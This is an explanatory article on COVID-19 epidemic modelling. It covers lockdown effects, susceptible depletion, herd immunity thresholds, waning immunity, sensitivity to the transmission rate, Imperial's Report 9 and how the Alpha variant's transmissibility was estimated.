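People also start to stay at home before the law requires it, when they see infections rising. Jarvis and colleagues note that Britons had been distancing for several days before the lockdown announcement. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, examined whether this had been enough to make infections fall. He worked backwards from the dates of deaths, using the distribution of times from infection to death, and assumed only that infections change smoothly from day to day. He concluded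 that fatal infections were probably already falling before the first full day of lockdown, 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to fall a day or two later.

An influential earlier analysis by Flaxman and colleagues credited lockdowns with most of the reduction. Their model allowed the reproduction number to change only on dates when a government announced a measure. When Wood used the same model but let the number change smoothly at any time, the decline again began before lockdown. This doesn't prove that the lockdown was unnecessary, since the earlier advice and closures were also government measures, and infections might have fallen more slowly without it. Smoothing can also bias the result by spreading a sudden drop over the days before it happened.

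*Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, however, found that the reproduction number was still significantly above 1 before lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries. Knock and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, found that lockdown was by far the most effective measure in England and estimated that starting it a week earlier could have roughly halved deaths. Lockdowns seem likely to have reduced transmission substantially, but by less than before-and-after comparisons suggest. These studies do not establish how much less.

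Voluntary caution also persists after rules end. Gimma, Munday and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed contacts through three English lockdowns and the periods between them. Even at their highest, after the government had eased restrictions, average contacts reached only about half the POLYMOD level. A model that restores the full contact matrix when a lockdown ends will therefore project too many infections, at least for the first months.

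For the same reason, a modeller projecting a new lockdown can easily count existing precautions twice. The 74% fall in the first CoMix survey is relative to normal life in 2005 and 2006. In the example country, the strict lockdown's β of 0.15 is likewise 75% below the unmitigated value of 0.6, but existing measures and cautious habits have already brought β down to 0.36. A modeller who takes another 75% off that gets 0.09. Infections would then appear to halve every 5.8 days instead of every 10.7, and the month's total would be about 6,600 instead of 17,800.

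## Depletion of the susceptible population

If the susceptible share of the example country is held at 90%, the projection with no additional restrictions gives 1.05 million infections over the month. Solving the SIR equations in full, so that this share falls as people are infected, lowers the total to about 880,000 and daily infections on day 30 from 134,000 to about 93,000. Over longer periods, the fall in the susceptible share determines when the epidemic peaks and how many people are never infected.

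### The threshold and the peak

Rt is Rc multiplied by the susceptible share of the population, so each infection lowers Rt slightly, even if the rules and people's behaviour stay the same. Rt reaches 1 when the susceptible share is 1/Rc, which means a share 1 − 1/Rc of the population is immune. In the example country, this happens at 44.4% immunity with no additional restrictions and at 16.7% under the partial lockdown. Under the strict lockdown, Rt is below 1 from the start.

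*Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* defines the herd immunity threshold as the point where the reproduction number falls below one in an otherwise uncontrolled epidemic. The threshold is reached when a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, which is 66.7% for an R0 of 3.0. Infections can fall under a partial lockdown when only a fifth of a country's people are immune. That country has not reached the threshold, and infections will grow again if the government lifts the rules.

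The height of the peak follows from the SIR equations. Dividing the equation for I by the equation for S removes time:

$$\frac{dI}{dS} = -1 + \frac{N}{R_c S}$$

With s and i for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, integrating this shows that the quantity i + s − (ln s)/Rc keeps the same value throughout the epidemic. Infections peak when s = 1/Rc. Setting the value at the peak equal to the value at the start, where the shares are s₀ and i₀, gives

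$$i_{\max} = i_0 + s_0 - \frac{1 + \ln(R_c s_0)}{R_c}$$

With no additional restrictions this is 0.901 − (1 + ln 1.62)/1.8 = 0.0774, or about 774,000 people infectious at once.

### Where the epidemic stops

The epidemic ends when nobody is infectious. Setting i to zero in the same conserved quantity gives the final-size equation, where s∞ is the share of the population that never catches the virus:

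$$s_\infty = s_0\, e^{-R_c (s_0 + i_0 - s_\infty)}$$

The exponent is the average number of times someone would be exposed to the virus during the wave, and the exponential is the chance of avoiding infection throughout. Because s∞ appears on both sides, modellers solve the equation numerically. The table shows the results, assuming that each set of rules stays in force indefinitely and immunity lasts.

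| Rules | Peak number infectious | Infected before the peak | Infected after the peak | Total further infections | Still susceptible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lockdown | 10,000 (day 0) | – | 0.21% | 0.21% | 89.8% |
| Partial lockdown | 35,300 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 14.1% | 75.9% |
| No additional restrictions | 774,000 | 34.4% | 24.5% | 58.9% | 31.1% |

With no additional restrictions, infections peak after about seven weeks. Under the partial lockdown, they take more than four months to peak, so a 30- or 60-day projection would show only the slow rise.

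A large share of infections comes after Rt has fallen to 1. With no additional restrictions, 774,000 people are infectious at that point and each still infects about one other person, which means about 155,000 new infections a day. Those people infect slightly fewer than one other person each, and the number keeps falling, but the chains of infection take weeks to die out. By then Rt is down to 0.56 and another 2.45 million people have caught the virus. Epidemiologists call these additional infections the overshoot. Oz, Rubinstein and Safra (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Superspreading Effect on Herd Immunity*, calculate the overshoot for populations in which people differ in how easily they catch and spread the virus, and conclude that limiting spread matters even for a country that aims to reach herd immunity through infection.

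Adding a latent stage, as in the SEIR model, changes the timing and height of the peak but not the final size, provided Rc is the same.

### Rebound after lifting

The strict lockdown prevents nearly all infections while it lasts, so it leaves nearly everyone susceptible. If the government lifts it, Rt returns to its starting value of 1.8 × 0.898, or about 1.62. A 60-day strict lockdown would reduce the number infectious from 10,000 to about 200, but growth at the old rate would bring it back to 10,000 a month after the lockdown ended, so the epidemic would be delayed by three months. If nothing else changed in that time, total further infections would reach 58.6% of the population, compared with 58.9% without the lockdown.

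*Modelling COVID-19 transmission in Africa* (Frost, Craig and colleagues, 2021) projected this kind of rebound for 52 African countries. It used an SEIR-type model with separate groups for mild, moderate and severe infections and an R0 of 3.1. Each country's lockdown lasted its actual or assumed length, from 17 days in Cabo Verde to 170 in Ethiopia. In the model, a moderate lockdown cut transmission by 25% and a hard one by 44%. After lockdown, transmission returned to 90% of its original level, except in a fourth scenario where distancing and isolation of the sick held it at 75% after a hard lockdown.

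Hard lockdowns without continued restrictions delayed the peak by weeks but lowered the peak number of severe infections by only 7% (Rwanda) to 35% (Egypt). With continued restrictions, peak total infections fell by 36% (Ghana and South Africa) to 58% (Namibia). In Ethiopia, the hard lockdown lowered the severe peak by about 101,000 cases, compared with about 124,000 under the moderate lockdown. The timing of the peaks may explain this difference. Under the moderate lockdown, the peak came on 18 August 2020, while restrictions were still in force, so the population had passed the herd immunity threshold for that level of transmission before they ended. The hard lockdown held infections back until it ended in early September, and the peak came seven weeks later, when transmission was nearly back to normal.

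Even the "hard" lockdown in this study would leave Rc at about 1.7 (3.1 × 0.56), so infections would keep growing during it. This lockdown is closer to the example country's "no additional restrictions" than to its strict lockdown. The exact dates are not very reliable because Frost and colleagues assumed the same percentage reductions everywhere and treated each country as one well-mixed population.

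*A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) reports a similar result for a population with an R0 of 2.5. In its simulations, restrictions of different strengths began on 15 March and were all lifted on 30 June. Only the strictest restrictions led to a severe second wave, and they resulted in more total infections than moderate restrictions did.

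Once the example country returns permanently to its existing measures, infections can grow again unless the susceptible share is at or below 55.6%. The smallest possible total infected is therefore 34.4% of the population. According to the final-size equation, the country would reach this minimum by holding Rc at about 1.4 until the wave ended. The partial lockdown, with an Rc of 1.2, is too strict to do so. It allows only a small wave, and if the government lifts it afterwards, a second wave brings the total to 50.8%.

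However, this is a poor argument for choosing milder rules. Even under the "optimal" policy, 3.4 million people become infected, and the policy is optimal only if no vaccine or better treatment arrives and immunity never fades. A government that expects a vaccine within a year gains much more from delay than the final-size equation implies.

### Lockdown as a smaller susceptible pool

In most of the models so far, a lockdown reduces β for everybody. Some modellers instead leave β unchanged and remove people from the susceptible pool, reasoning that someone shut in at home cannot catch the virus. If A is the number of susceptible people still circulating, there are βAI/N new infections per day.

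Lowering β and removing people from the susceptible population can at first give identical curves. In the example country, the partial lockdown lowers β by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Confining a third of the susceptible population, 3 million people, while keeping β at 0.36 also gives 2,160 new infections on the first day and an Rt of 1.08. But with confinement, each infection takes a bigger share of a smaller susceptible pool, so the epidemic ends sooner, after infecting 9.7% of the population instead of 14.1%. The 3 million rejoin that pool when the lockdown ends. Confinement is the closer model if a lockdown divides people into those who mix normally and those who meet nobody, and a lower β is closer if everyone mixes less. The contact surveys mostly support the lower β, although essential workers clearly keep more contacts than people working from home.

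Mugisha, Ssebuliba and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematical modeling of COVID-19 transmission dynamics in Uganda*, estimated that Uganda's first measures left 10% of susceptible people available for infection, mainly essential workers and people who ignored the rules. They compared three levels of easing from day 58. If the available share stayed at 10%, hospital patients would peak at 369 within a year. The peak would be 844 at 30% and more than 15,000 at 50%, compared with about 3,200 hospital beds in the country.

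The reproduction number explains the jump between 30% and 50%. The paper's formula and parameter values give a reproduction number of about 0.21 with 10% available, 0.62 with 30% and 1.03 with 50%. At the two lower levels every outbreak dies out, so the only patients are infected travellers and the few people they infect. At 50% the epidemic can just sustain itself.

The lockdown in Mugisha and colleagues' model only lowers the transmission rate, although they say it makes part of the population impossible to infect. The available share b appears only in the product βbSI/N, where S is the whole susceptible population. Cutting b to 10% has exactly the same effect as cutting β by 90%, and everyone in S can still be infected. They describe day 300 as the best time to let 75% of people resume normal life, but their simulations end on day 365. The same formula gives a reproduction number of about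 1.55 at 75%, so any infection that remained or arrived from abroad could start a wave after the simulations end.

Zhang and Kapoor (2025), in *Models for SARS-CoV-2 health policies*, model people under lockdown as a separate group that cannot catch the virus. When restrictions end, these people return to the susceptible group over 30 or 60 days. Unlike the earlier Indian model by Sardar and colleagues, this one divides by the whole population, so confining people reduces transmission. Zhang and Kapoor made projections from June 2021 for NITI Aayog, an Indian government policy body. They used the growth in cases and deaths to estimate how many people had been released before India's second wave, then used that number to project later reopenings.

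For the Omicron variant, the pessimistic scenario peaked at 1,013,000 confirmed cases a day without a lockdown. A lockdown from 23 December 2021 that removed 15% of susceptible people lowered the peak to 380,000, and one that removed 25% lowered it to 214,000. Confining 15% of people has such a large effect partly because the lockdown also stops the reopening, which continues to release people in the scenario without a lockdown.

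The separate pool makes it easy to explore what happens when people return to normal life at different speeds, but nobody can observe its size. Zhang and Kapoor inferred its size, the transmission rate and more than ten other quantities from the epidemic curve, and they acknowledge that many combinations of values would probably fit about as well.

### The UK model that predicted saturation

*A reductive analysis of a compartmental model for COVID-19* (Ananthakrishna and Kumar, 2020) is the clearest example of the danger of inferring the size of the susceptible population from a case curve. The paper fits a model to British case counts up to about 1 June 2020 and projects that the total would level off at about 352,000 around late July if the lockdown continued. The model uses an "accessible population", the people the virus can reach under the current rules. In the model's simplest form,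 cumulative cases follow a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then flattens as it approaches the size of that population.

They estimated the size of the susceptible population by lowering it step by step from 500,000 until the curve passed through as many data points as possible, which gave 290,000. A fuller version of the model, with quarantine and contact tracing, used 375,000, or about 0.6% of the UK population. Both versions fitted the data well, but the simpler one levelled off about a month earlier, at 290,000 cases.

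The UK's official count passed 352,000 in September 2020 and one million on 31 October. These figures do not by themselves refute the projection, because it assumed that the lockdown would continue and the government relaxed it over the summer. A better test is whether the epidemic slowed in the spring because the virus was running out of people to infect, and the evidence on that is strongly against the model.

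Even if testing had found only one infection in ten, 352,000 cases would mean 3.5 million infections, about 5% of the population. Depletion on that scale lowers Rt by about 5% if people mix evenly. The first CoMix survey found a drop in contacts large enough on its own to bring the reproduction number well below 1. The fitted values are also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind them. Ananthakrishna and Kumar write that the whole population is accessible when no restrictions apply, yet they fitted an accessible population of 327,000 for the weeks before lockdown, smaller than in their full model of the lockdown. They acknowledge that they cannot show from their equations that the accessible population is a small fraction of the total.

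So the fall in contacts almost certainly caused the decline that was modelled as depletion. The two causes are easy to confuse because they produce similar curves. Under the example country's strict lockdown, cumulative infections level off at about 21,000. A modeller who fitted a logistic curve to that total would conclude that the virus could reach only about 21,000 people, although nearly 9 million remain susceptible. The error does little harm while the lockdown lasts, but relying on it to decide whether to lift the lockdown could be disastrous.

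### Uneven contact rates

The SIR threshold assumes that everyone is equally likely to catch the virus and pass it on, but people with many contacts tend to catch it early. Once they are immune, the people who remain susceptible are on average less likely to catch it and would infect fewer others, so Rt falls faster than the susceptible share.

To calculate how much differences in social activity could matter, Britton and colleagues divided the population into six age groups and split each one into people with normal activity (50%), half the normal number of contacts (25%) and twice the normal number (25%). Someone with twice the contacts is twice as likely to catch the virus and then infects twice as many people, so they contribute four times as much to transmission. If age has no effect, the most active quarter accounts for 64% of R0.

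To find the threshold, the researchers simulated a first epidemic under restrictions, lifted the restrictions after it ended, and looked for the mildest first epidemic that prevented a second one.

| Population | Threshold if R0 is 2.5 | Threshold if R0 is 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Age groups only | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Activity levels only | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Age groups and activity levels | 43.0% | 49.1% |

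At the 43% threshold, 72% of highly active people aged 20 to 39 have had the virus, compared with 15% of the least active people over 60. The 43% threshold applies only to immunity gained through infection. A vaccine given to people at random would still have to protect 60% of the population, because it would not reach the most active people first. Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and call the 43% an illustration, not a best estimate.

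Other researchers estimated much lower thresholds. Gabriela Gomes and colleagues let susceptibility or exposure vary continuously from person to person, and *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2022) later derived explicit formulas for the threshold in such models. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a review critical of lockdowns, cites one model with a threshold of 10–25% for an R0 of 3 and another, fitted to actual outbreaks, with a threshold of 10–20%. If those figures were right, several badly hit cities would have reached herd immunity by the summer of 2020.

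The most convincing reply came from Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2020), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, who accept that uneven contacts matter but distinguish lasting differences between people from temporary ones. In their model Rt depends on a power of the susceptible share:

$$R_t = R_0\, s^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{threshold} = 1 - R_0^{-1/\lambda}$$

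The exponent λ, which they call the immunity factor, is 1 if everyone is alike and larger if people differ. (It is unrelated to the eigenvalue λ used earlier for contact matrices.) They estimated λ at 4 to 5 in the first wave, using hospital and death data for New York City and Chicago and data on US states. With an R0 of 3.0, that gives a threshold of only 20–24%. But they estimated the lasting value of λ at about 2, which gives a threshold of 42%.

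The difference arises because people's social lives change. Someone who goes to several parties in one week is more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on a few days later. A fast first wave therefore infects mainly the people who are most active at the time, and infections fall early. A few months later, other people are more active, and many of them are still susceptible. Tkachenko and colleagues call the temporary state after the first wave transient collective immunity. They expected almost no second wave in New York in the summer of 2020 but warned that later waves could still come. The city had another large wave the following winter. A threshold fitted to the decline of a first wave may also include some of the effect of restrictions and caution, which is also a problem with the British model.

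λ is hard to know when making a projection. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, call the effect of variable susceptibility almost impossible to measure, but show that a model can represent it by treating a fixed share of the population as if it were already immune. This gives the smaller-pool method some justification, but does not justify a pool of 0.6%. Uneven contacts make little difference to a 30-day projection with few people infected, but ignoring them in an SIR projection of a whole wave probably gives too many infections.

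### How the pool refills

All the final sizes above assume that nobody catches the virus twice. Britton and colleagues make that assumption explicitly, and Mugisha and colleagues set the rate at which immunity fades to zero. To drop it, a modeller moves people from the removed group back to the susceptible group at a rate ω, one divided by the average duration of immunity:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{S I}{N} + \omega R$$

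The same term is subtracted in the equation for R. Suppose immunity in the example country lasts a year on average. At the end of the wave with no additional restrictions, 68.9% of people are immune and Rt is 0.56. If infections stay rare, immunity falls to the 44.4% threshold after a little over five months, and the virus can spread again even if the rules don't change. After some smaller waves, the epidemic settles at about 12,000 new infections a day. Cumulative infections then rise without limit, so the epidemic no longer has a final size.

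A new variant can have a similar effect within weeks. If it spreads at the same rate as the old one but can infect half the people immune to the old one, the susceptible share after that wave rises from 31% to 66%, and Rt from 0.56 to 1.18. A variant that also transmits more easily raises β as well. Early growth depends on β multiplied by the susceptible share, so the two effects cannot be separated using case counts alone.

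Vaccine protection fades too. Zhang and Kapoor assumed that two doses reduce the risk of infection by 80% at first and by 40% after four months. In a fully vaccinated population with no previous infections, the risk would then rise from 20% to 60% of an unvaccinated population's, and Rt would triple without any change in the rules. In one of their Omicron scenarios, protection is halved again, which raises the risk to 80% of an unvaccinated population's.

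Under these assumptions, vaccination alone might never reach the threshold. Britton and colleagues give the coverage needed as (1 − 1/R0)/E, where E is the reduction in risk. With an R0 of 3.0, 83% of people would have to receive a vaccine that is 80% effective. For a vaccine that is 40% effective, the formula gives 167%, so even vaccinating everyone would leave Rt at 1.8.

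## How sensitive the result is to the transmission rate

Modellers' estimates of the transmission rate, β, are often off by more than 10%. During England's November 2020 lockdown, transmission was about 15% higher than Davies and colleagues had projected.

The table shows how a 10% error in β affects the projection for the example country. In each scenario, β is 10% higher and everything else stays the same.

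| Rules | β | Infections in the first 30 days | Share infected over the whole wave | Peak number infectious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lockdown | 0.15 → 0.165 | 17,800 → 22,700 | 0.21% → 0.29% | 10,000 (day 0) in both cases |
| Partial lockdown | 0.24 → 0.264 | 83,000 → 130,000 | 14.1% → 27.4% | 35,300 → 129,000 |
| No additional restrictions | 0.36 → 0.396 | 880,000 → 1.73 million | 58.9% → 65.4% | 774,000 → 1.04 million |

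Raising the transmission rate β by 10% roughly doubles infections over 30 days in the scenario with no additional restrictions, which is the most sensitive of the three. The increase adds 0.1βs to the daily growth rate, where s is the susceptible share of the population, so an error in β compounds fastest where β is already high. Over the whole wave, the depletion of susceptible people limits the error, because total infections can't exceed the 90% of the population who were susceptible at the start.

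The partial lockdown has no such brake. Its total nearly doubles, and its peak is 3.7 times as high and comes about a month earlier. The reason is that its Rt starts only just above 1. For a small wave, the final-size equation reduces to roughly

$$\text{share infected} \approx \frac{2 s_0 (R_t - 1)}{R_t^2}$$

where s₀ and Rt are the values at the start. What matters is how far Rt lies above 1. A 10% rise in β takes Rt from 1.08 to 1.188, but it takes the excess over 1 from 0.08 to 0.188. The doubling time falls from 43 days to 18.

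If β is instead 10% lower than assumed, Rt under the partial lockdown is 0.97 and only 2.4% of the population catches the virus. A 10% error in either direction can therefore make the difference between an epidemic that fades away and one that infects more than a quarter of the country. With no additional restrictions, the same error changes the share infected to between 50% and 65%. Under the strict lockdown, β would have to be 48% higher than assumed before infections began to grow.

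### Imperial College's Report 9

The best-known projections of the pandemic, in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), show the same pattern. They cover Great Britain and the United States and were published on 16 March 2020, a week before the first British lockdown.

They adapted an individual-based model they had built for pandemic influenza. It places simulated people in households across a map of population density and assigns them to schools and workplaces using census and commuting data. About a third of transmission takes place at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community. On average, 6.5 days pass between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. People with symptoms are 50% more infectious than those without, and infectiousness varies widely between individuals.

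The team took a baseline R0 of 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. Raising R0 across that range corresponds to raising β by 30%. They set the timing of the epidemic so that the model matched the deaths recorded by 14 March. They assumed that 4.4% of infected people need hospital care, 30% of hospitalised patients need intensive care, and 0.9% of all infected people die.

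The team considered five interventions and had to guess how people would respond to each.

| Intervention | Contacts that fall | Contacts that rise | Households or people complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of people with symptoms for 7 days | Outside the home, by 75% | None | 70% |
| Quarantine of their households for 14 days | In the community, by 75% | At home, by 100% | 50% |
| Distancing by people over 70 | At work, by 50%; elsewhere outside the home, by 75% | At home, by 25% | 75% |
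| Distancing by everyone | At work, by 25%; in the community, by 75% | At home, by 25% | – |
| Closing all schools and most universities | At school and university | At home for students' families, by 50%; in the community, by 25% | – |

In an unmitigated epidemic, which the team considered unlikely, the model has 81% of people infected and 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, and 2.2 million deaths in the United States. (For an R0 of 2.4, the final-size equation gives 88%. The model's figure is probably lower because infectious people soon run out of new contacts in their own household or neighbourhood.)

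The team compared mitigation with suppression. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves the reproduction number above 1, and the epidemic eventually ends through immunity. Suppression brings the reproduction number below 1 and has to continue, at least on and off, until a vaccine is available.

The mitigation policies mostly last three months. The best of them combines case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by the over-70s. It cuts peak demand for intensive care by two-thirds and halves deaths, which still leaves about 250,000 deaths and eight times as many intensive care patients as hospitals could take. If schools close as well, deaths fall by 29% instead of 49%, because the rebound after the measures end is bigger.

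Ferguson and colleagues say that the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly depends on R0. This holds for their best mitigation package, which prevents 49% of deaths whether R0 is 2.2 or 2.4, but it holds less well once schools close, when the reduction is 29% for an R0 of 2.4 and only 19% for 2.2.

They concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. The decisive new information was a higher estimate of how many intensive care beds patients would need, rather than a new value of R0. They had doubled that estimate within days of publication because of experience in Italy and Britain.

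### Deaths under on and off triggers

Because suppression might have to last 18 months or more, the team also simulated a policy that switches itself on and off. General distancing, and school closure if the package includes it, begin when new intensive care cases in a week exceed an "on" trigger. They stop when weekly cases fall to a quarter of that number. Case isolation and household quarantine, where used, stay in place throughout. With an on trigger of 60 cases, the model gives these deaths in Great Britain over two years:

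| R0 | No action | Isolation, quarantine and distancing | Isolation, distancing and school closure | All four measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 6,400 | 5,600 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 62,000 | 9,700 | 6,900 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000 | 12,000 | 8,700 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, deaths rise by 34% with no action but more than double under every package. However, the same change in R0 adds the most deaths with no action (140,000), compared with 63,000 under the weakest package and 6,400 under the strongest. A minister who wants to know how many people might die can rely more on the projection for the strongest package, even though its percentage error is larger.

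The weakest package behaves like the example country's partial lockdown. Under this package, peak demand for intensive care is 3,300 beds with an R0 of 2.0 and 7,600 with an R0 of 2.2. Britain could provide about 5,000 at most, so a 10% increase in R0, well within the range the team considered plausible, pushes demand above capacity.

Ferguson and colleagues describe the triggered policies as robust to uncertainty in R0. Under the strongest package, that seems right for deaths, but only because the restrictions last longer when R0 is higher. General distancing is in force 58% of the time if R0 is 2.0 and 85% if it is 2.6. Under the weakest package, the time spent distancing falls from 96% to 68% as R0 rises, presumably because so many people catch the virus that immunity brings cases down.

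The choice of trigger can matter more than R0. If R0 is 2.6 and the government waits for 400 intensive care cases a week instead of 60, deaths under the strongest package rise from 12,000 to 48,000.

### Other inputs in the same model

R0 is one of many uncertain numbers in this model. The model's code, CovidSim, has 940 input parameters, but many of them, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 runs. In 2021, researchers tested the effect of 19 of the parameters that were used, chosen partly on the advice of Imperial's modellers. They ran the code about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, drawing the 19 values from plausible ranges and keeping R0 and the triggers fixed.

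For the strongest package with an R0 of 2.4 and an on trigger of 60, the average number of projected deaths was almost twice the 8,700 in the table, and the least favourable combinations of inputs gave five to six times as many. The standard deviation was about 20% of the mean for the inputs and 61% for the projected deaths, so the model roughly tripled the uncertainty. In a second scenario, with an R0 of 2.6 and later triggers, the model doubled the uncertainty.

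Three inputs together explained half of the variation in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: the latent period, the delay before case isolation begins, and the share of community contacts that remain under distancing. At least two of them directly affect how much a given rule reduces transmission, so an error in those inputs has much the same effect as an error in β.

The deaths that Britain recorded fell outside even these wide ranges. The simulated epidemics started too slowly whatever the 19 values were, which suggests that the virus had been spreading for longer than the team assumed. Varying the inputs can't correct a wrong starting point or make up for something missing from the model, such as essential workers. Nguyen (2024), in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, points to such gaps and argues that an exact match with events would have been surprising even from the viewpoint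 of March 2020. Ferguson and colleagues had not promised an exact match, and their main conclusion, that only several measures together could prevent intensive care from being overwhelmed, holds even if the projected deaths were wrong by a factor of two or three.

### When β is almost the only difference

Some projections show the effect of β more clearly because their scenarios differ in little else. *Forecasting the transmission of Covid-19 in India* (Jha, 2020) uses an SEIRD model, an SEIR model with a separate group for deaths. Jha calculated the reproduction number from the growth in reported cases and let β vary over time accordingly. Cases grew by about 20% a day in March, but by late May they were doubling about every 16 days. With an infectious period of 12.7 days, the slower growth in May implies a reproduction number of about 1.6.

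From 28 May, each scenario moves the growth rate in a straight line to a new value over 30 days and then continues.

| Growth rate after 28 May 2020 | Total infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Falls drastically | – | 25,000–50,000 |
| "Most likely" case | 3.5 million | Almost 140,000 |
| Stays the same | About 8 million | More than 300,000 |
| Rises | – | 500,000 |

Deaths differ at least tenfold between the first and last rows, although the virus, the country and the starting date are the same. The ranking is believable, but the totals also depend on how many people were susceptible at the start. Jha states that this was a tenth of the population, or about 140 million people. A constant reproduction number of 1.6 would infect 64% of them, or 90 million, rather than the projected 8 million. But to get his starting values, he divides the first 88 infections by 14 million, and 64% of that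 is 9 million. The model therefore seems to have run with about 1% of India's population, a pool nearly as small as the one in the British model that predicted saturation.

James Annan, a climate scientist who also modelled the British epidemic, revised a projection within weeks when transmission turned out lower than he had expected. On 3 January 2021, a more transmissible variant was spreading quickly, but the government still intended to open schools and had ruled out another lockdown. On the blog julesandjames, Annan projected about 186,000 deaths by the end of March, 113,000 more than the total so far. The government closed schools and imposed a lockdown almost immediately, and cases dropped sharply. When Annan refitted the model later that month, assuming a six-week lockdown, it gave 114,000 deaths, 28,000 more than the total by then.

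Part of the revision reflects the lockdown, since the first run assumed there would be none. But Annan notes that cases also fell faster than in LSHTM's most optimistic scenario, in which the reproduction number (Rt) dropped to a little below 1. Projections are as sensitive to Rt just below 1 as they are just above it. If Rt stays constant and the depletion of susceptible people is ignored, each infectious person leads to Rt/(1 − Rt) further infections in total, which is 19 if Rt is 0.95 and 4 if it is 0.8. Two modellers who both expect a lockdown to work could therefore differ nearly fivefold in how many more infections they project.

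The new figure was too low, as the official count reached about 127,000 deaths by the end of March. Annan had described the six-week lockdown, and what would follow it, as pure speculation. He also ran the model with the lockdown starting three weeks earlier, which gave about 84,000 deaths by then, 30,000 fewer than with the original start date.

### A more transmissible variant

The variant in Annan's projections was B.1.1.7, later called Alpha. When a variant like this appears, modellers have to convert the old virus's transmission rate, β, into a rate for the new one. They can multiply β by a constant, which raises transmission by the same percentage under any level of restrictions, or add a fixed amount to the reproduction number.

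Volz, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, used ordinary test results to count B.1.1.7 cases separately, by area and week, during the November 2020 lockdown. They could do this because a PCR test used widely in England looks for several of the virus's genes, and a mutation in B.1.1.7 stops the test from detecting one of them. In their January 2021 preprint, they estimated that the variant's reproduction number was either 50–75% higher than that of other variants or higher by 0.4 to 0.7. The percentage increase and the fixed increase fitted the data equally well.

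They have very different consequences when the rules change:

| Reproduction number of the older variants | Multiplied by 1.5 to 1.75 | Increased by 0.4 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90–1.05 | 1.0–1.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.50–1.75 | 1.4–1.7 |
| 3.0 | 4.50–5.25 | 3.4–3.7 |

At a transmission rate of 1.0, the two methods give nearly the same result. At 0.6, multiplication mostly gives a shrinking epidemic, meaning a strict lockdown still works, while addition gives one that is level or growing. At 3.0, roughly the value for normal life, multiplication gives the more pessimistic projection.

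The November data could not show whether the new variant's reproduction number exceeded that of the older variants by a fixed ratio or a fixed amount, because the lockdown held the older variants' reproduction number at an average of 0.92. One of the team's analyses gave a mean ratio of 1.56 and a mean difference of 0.51. Multiplying 0.92 by 1.56 gives 1.44, and adding 0.51 gives 1.43. Only data from periods with much stricter or much looser rules could have shown which was right, and ministers needed an answer for those rules.

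NERVTAG (2020), a group that advised the British government on new respiratory viruses, had early versions of both figures on 21 December. Imperial estimated a ratio of 1.47 and differences of 0.39 and 0.45, while LSHTM estimated the increase at 56%. The group was highly confident that the variant spread faster, but it did not know why.

Volz and colleagues explain that a variant's advantage in R is best treated as a ratio if the virus passes more easily between any two people, and as a fixed difference if it gains only in certain groups or settings. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician, objected to simple arithmetic of either kind in StatsChat's *The new variant, R, and why it's more complicated than that* (2021). If a lockdown reduces R from 2.5 to 0.8 and a variant is 1.3 times as transmissible, multiplication gives an R of 1.04, which suggests that the lockdown will narrowly fail. But even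 a perfect lockdown would let the virus spread within households for a time before stopping it there. Lumley argued that only a model that includes households could show whether the lockdown would work.

Ferguson, Johnson and Volz, in *How do contact patterns affect VOC transmission advantage?*, put this into a formula. Suppose the old virus has a probability p of passing from one person to another during a contact, and the variant is x times as infectious at every moment of it. The ratio of the two reproduction numbers is then

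$$\frac{R'}{R} = \frac{1-(1-p)^x}{p}$$

If x is 2, this simplifies to 2 − p. For brief contacts, where p is close to zero, the variant's reproduction number is nearly double the old virus's. If the old virus infects half of an infectious person's household, the ratio is only 1.5, because some of the people the variant could infect would have caught the old virus anyway. A lockdown removes the brief contacts and leaves the long ones, so the variant's advantage shrinks. It grows again when the rules ease, so a projection of reopening based on the ratio seen during lockdown will be too optimistic.

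Events in January 2021 suggest that the variant multiplied R rather than adding a fixed amount to it. *Transmissibility and severity of VOC 202012/01 in England* had projected that measures like November's would probably not bring Rt below 1 unless schools and universities also closed. They did close, and *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* gives an Rt of about 0.8 in three regions where the variant caused at least 80% of infections. If the variant multiplies R by 1.5 to 1.75, the older variants would have had an Rt of 0.46 to 0.53 under the same rules. If it adds 0.4 to 0.7, they would have had an Rt of 0.1 to 0.4, which is hard to believe when the first national lockdown had brought it down to 0.7 to 0.9. Even the multiplied figures look low. People may have complied better in January, or the ratio may have been smaller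 than Volz and colleagues thought. *Changes in symptomatology* estimates it at 1.35, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.69.

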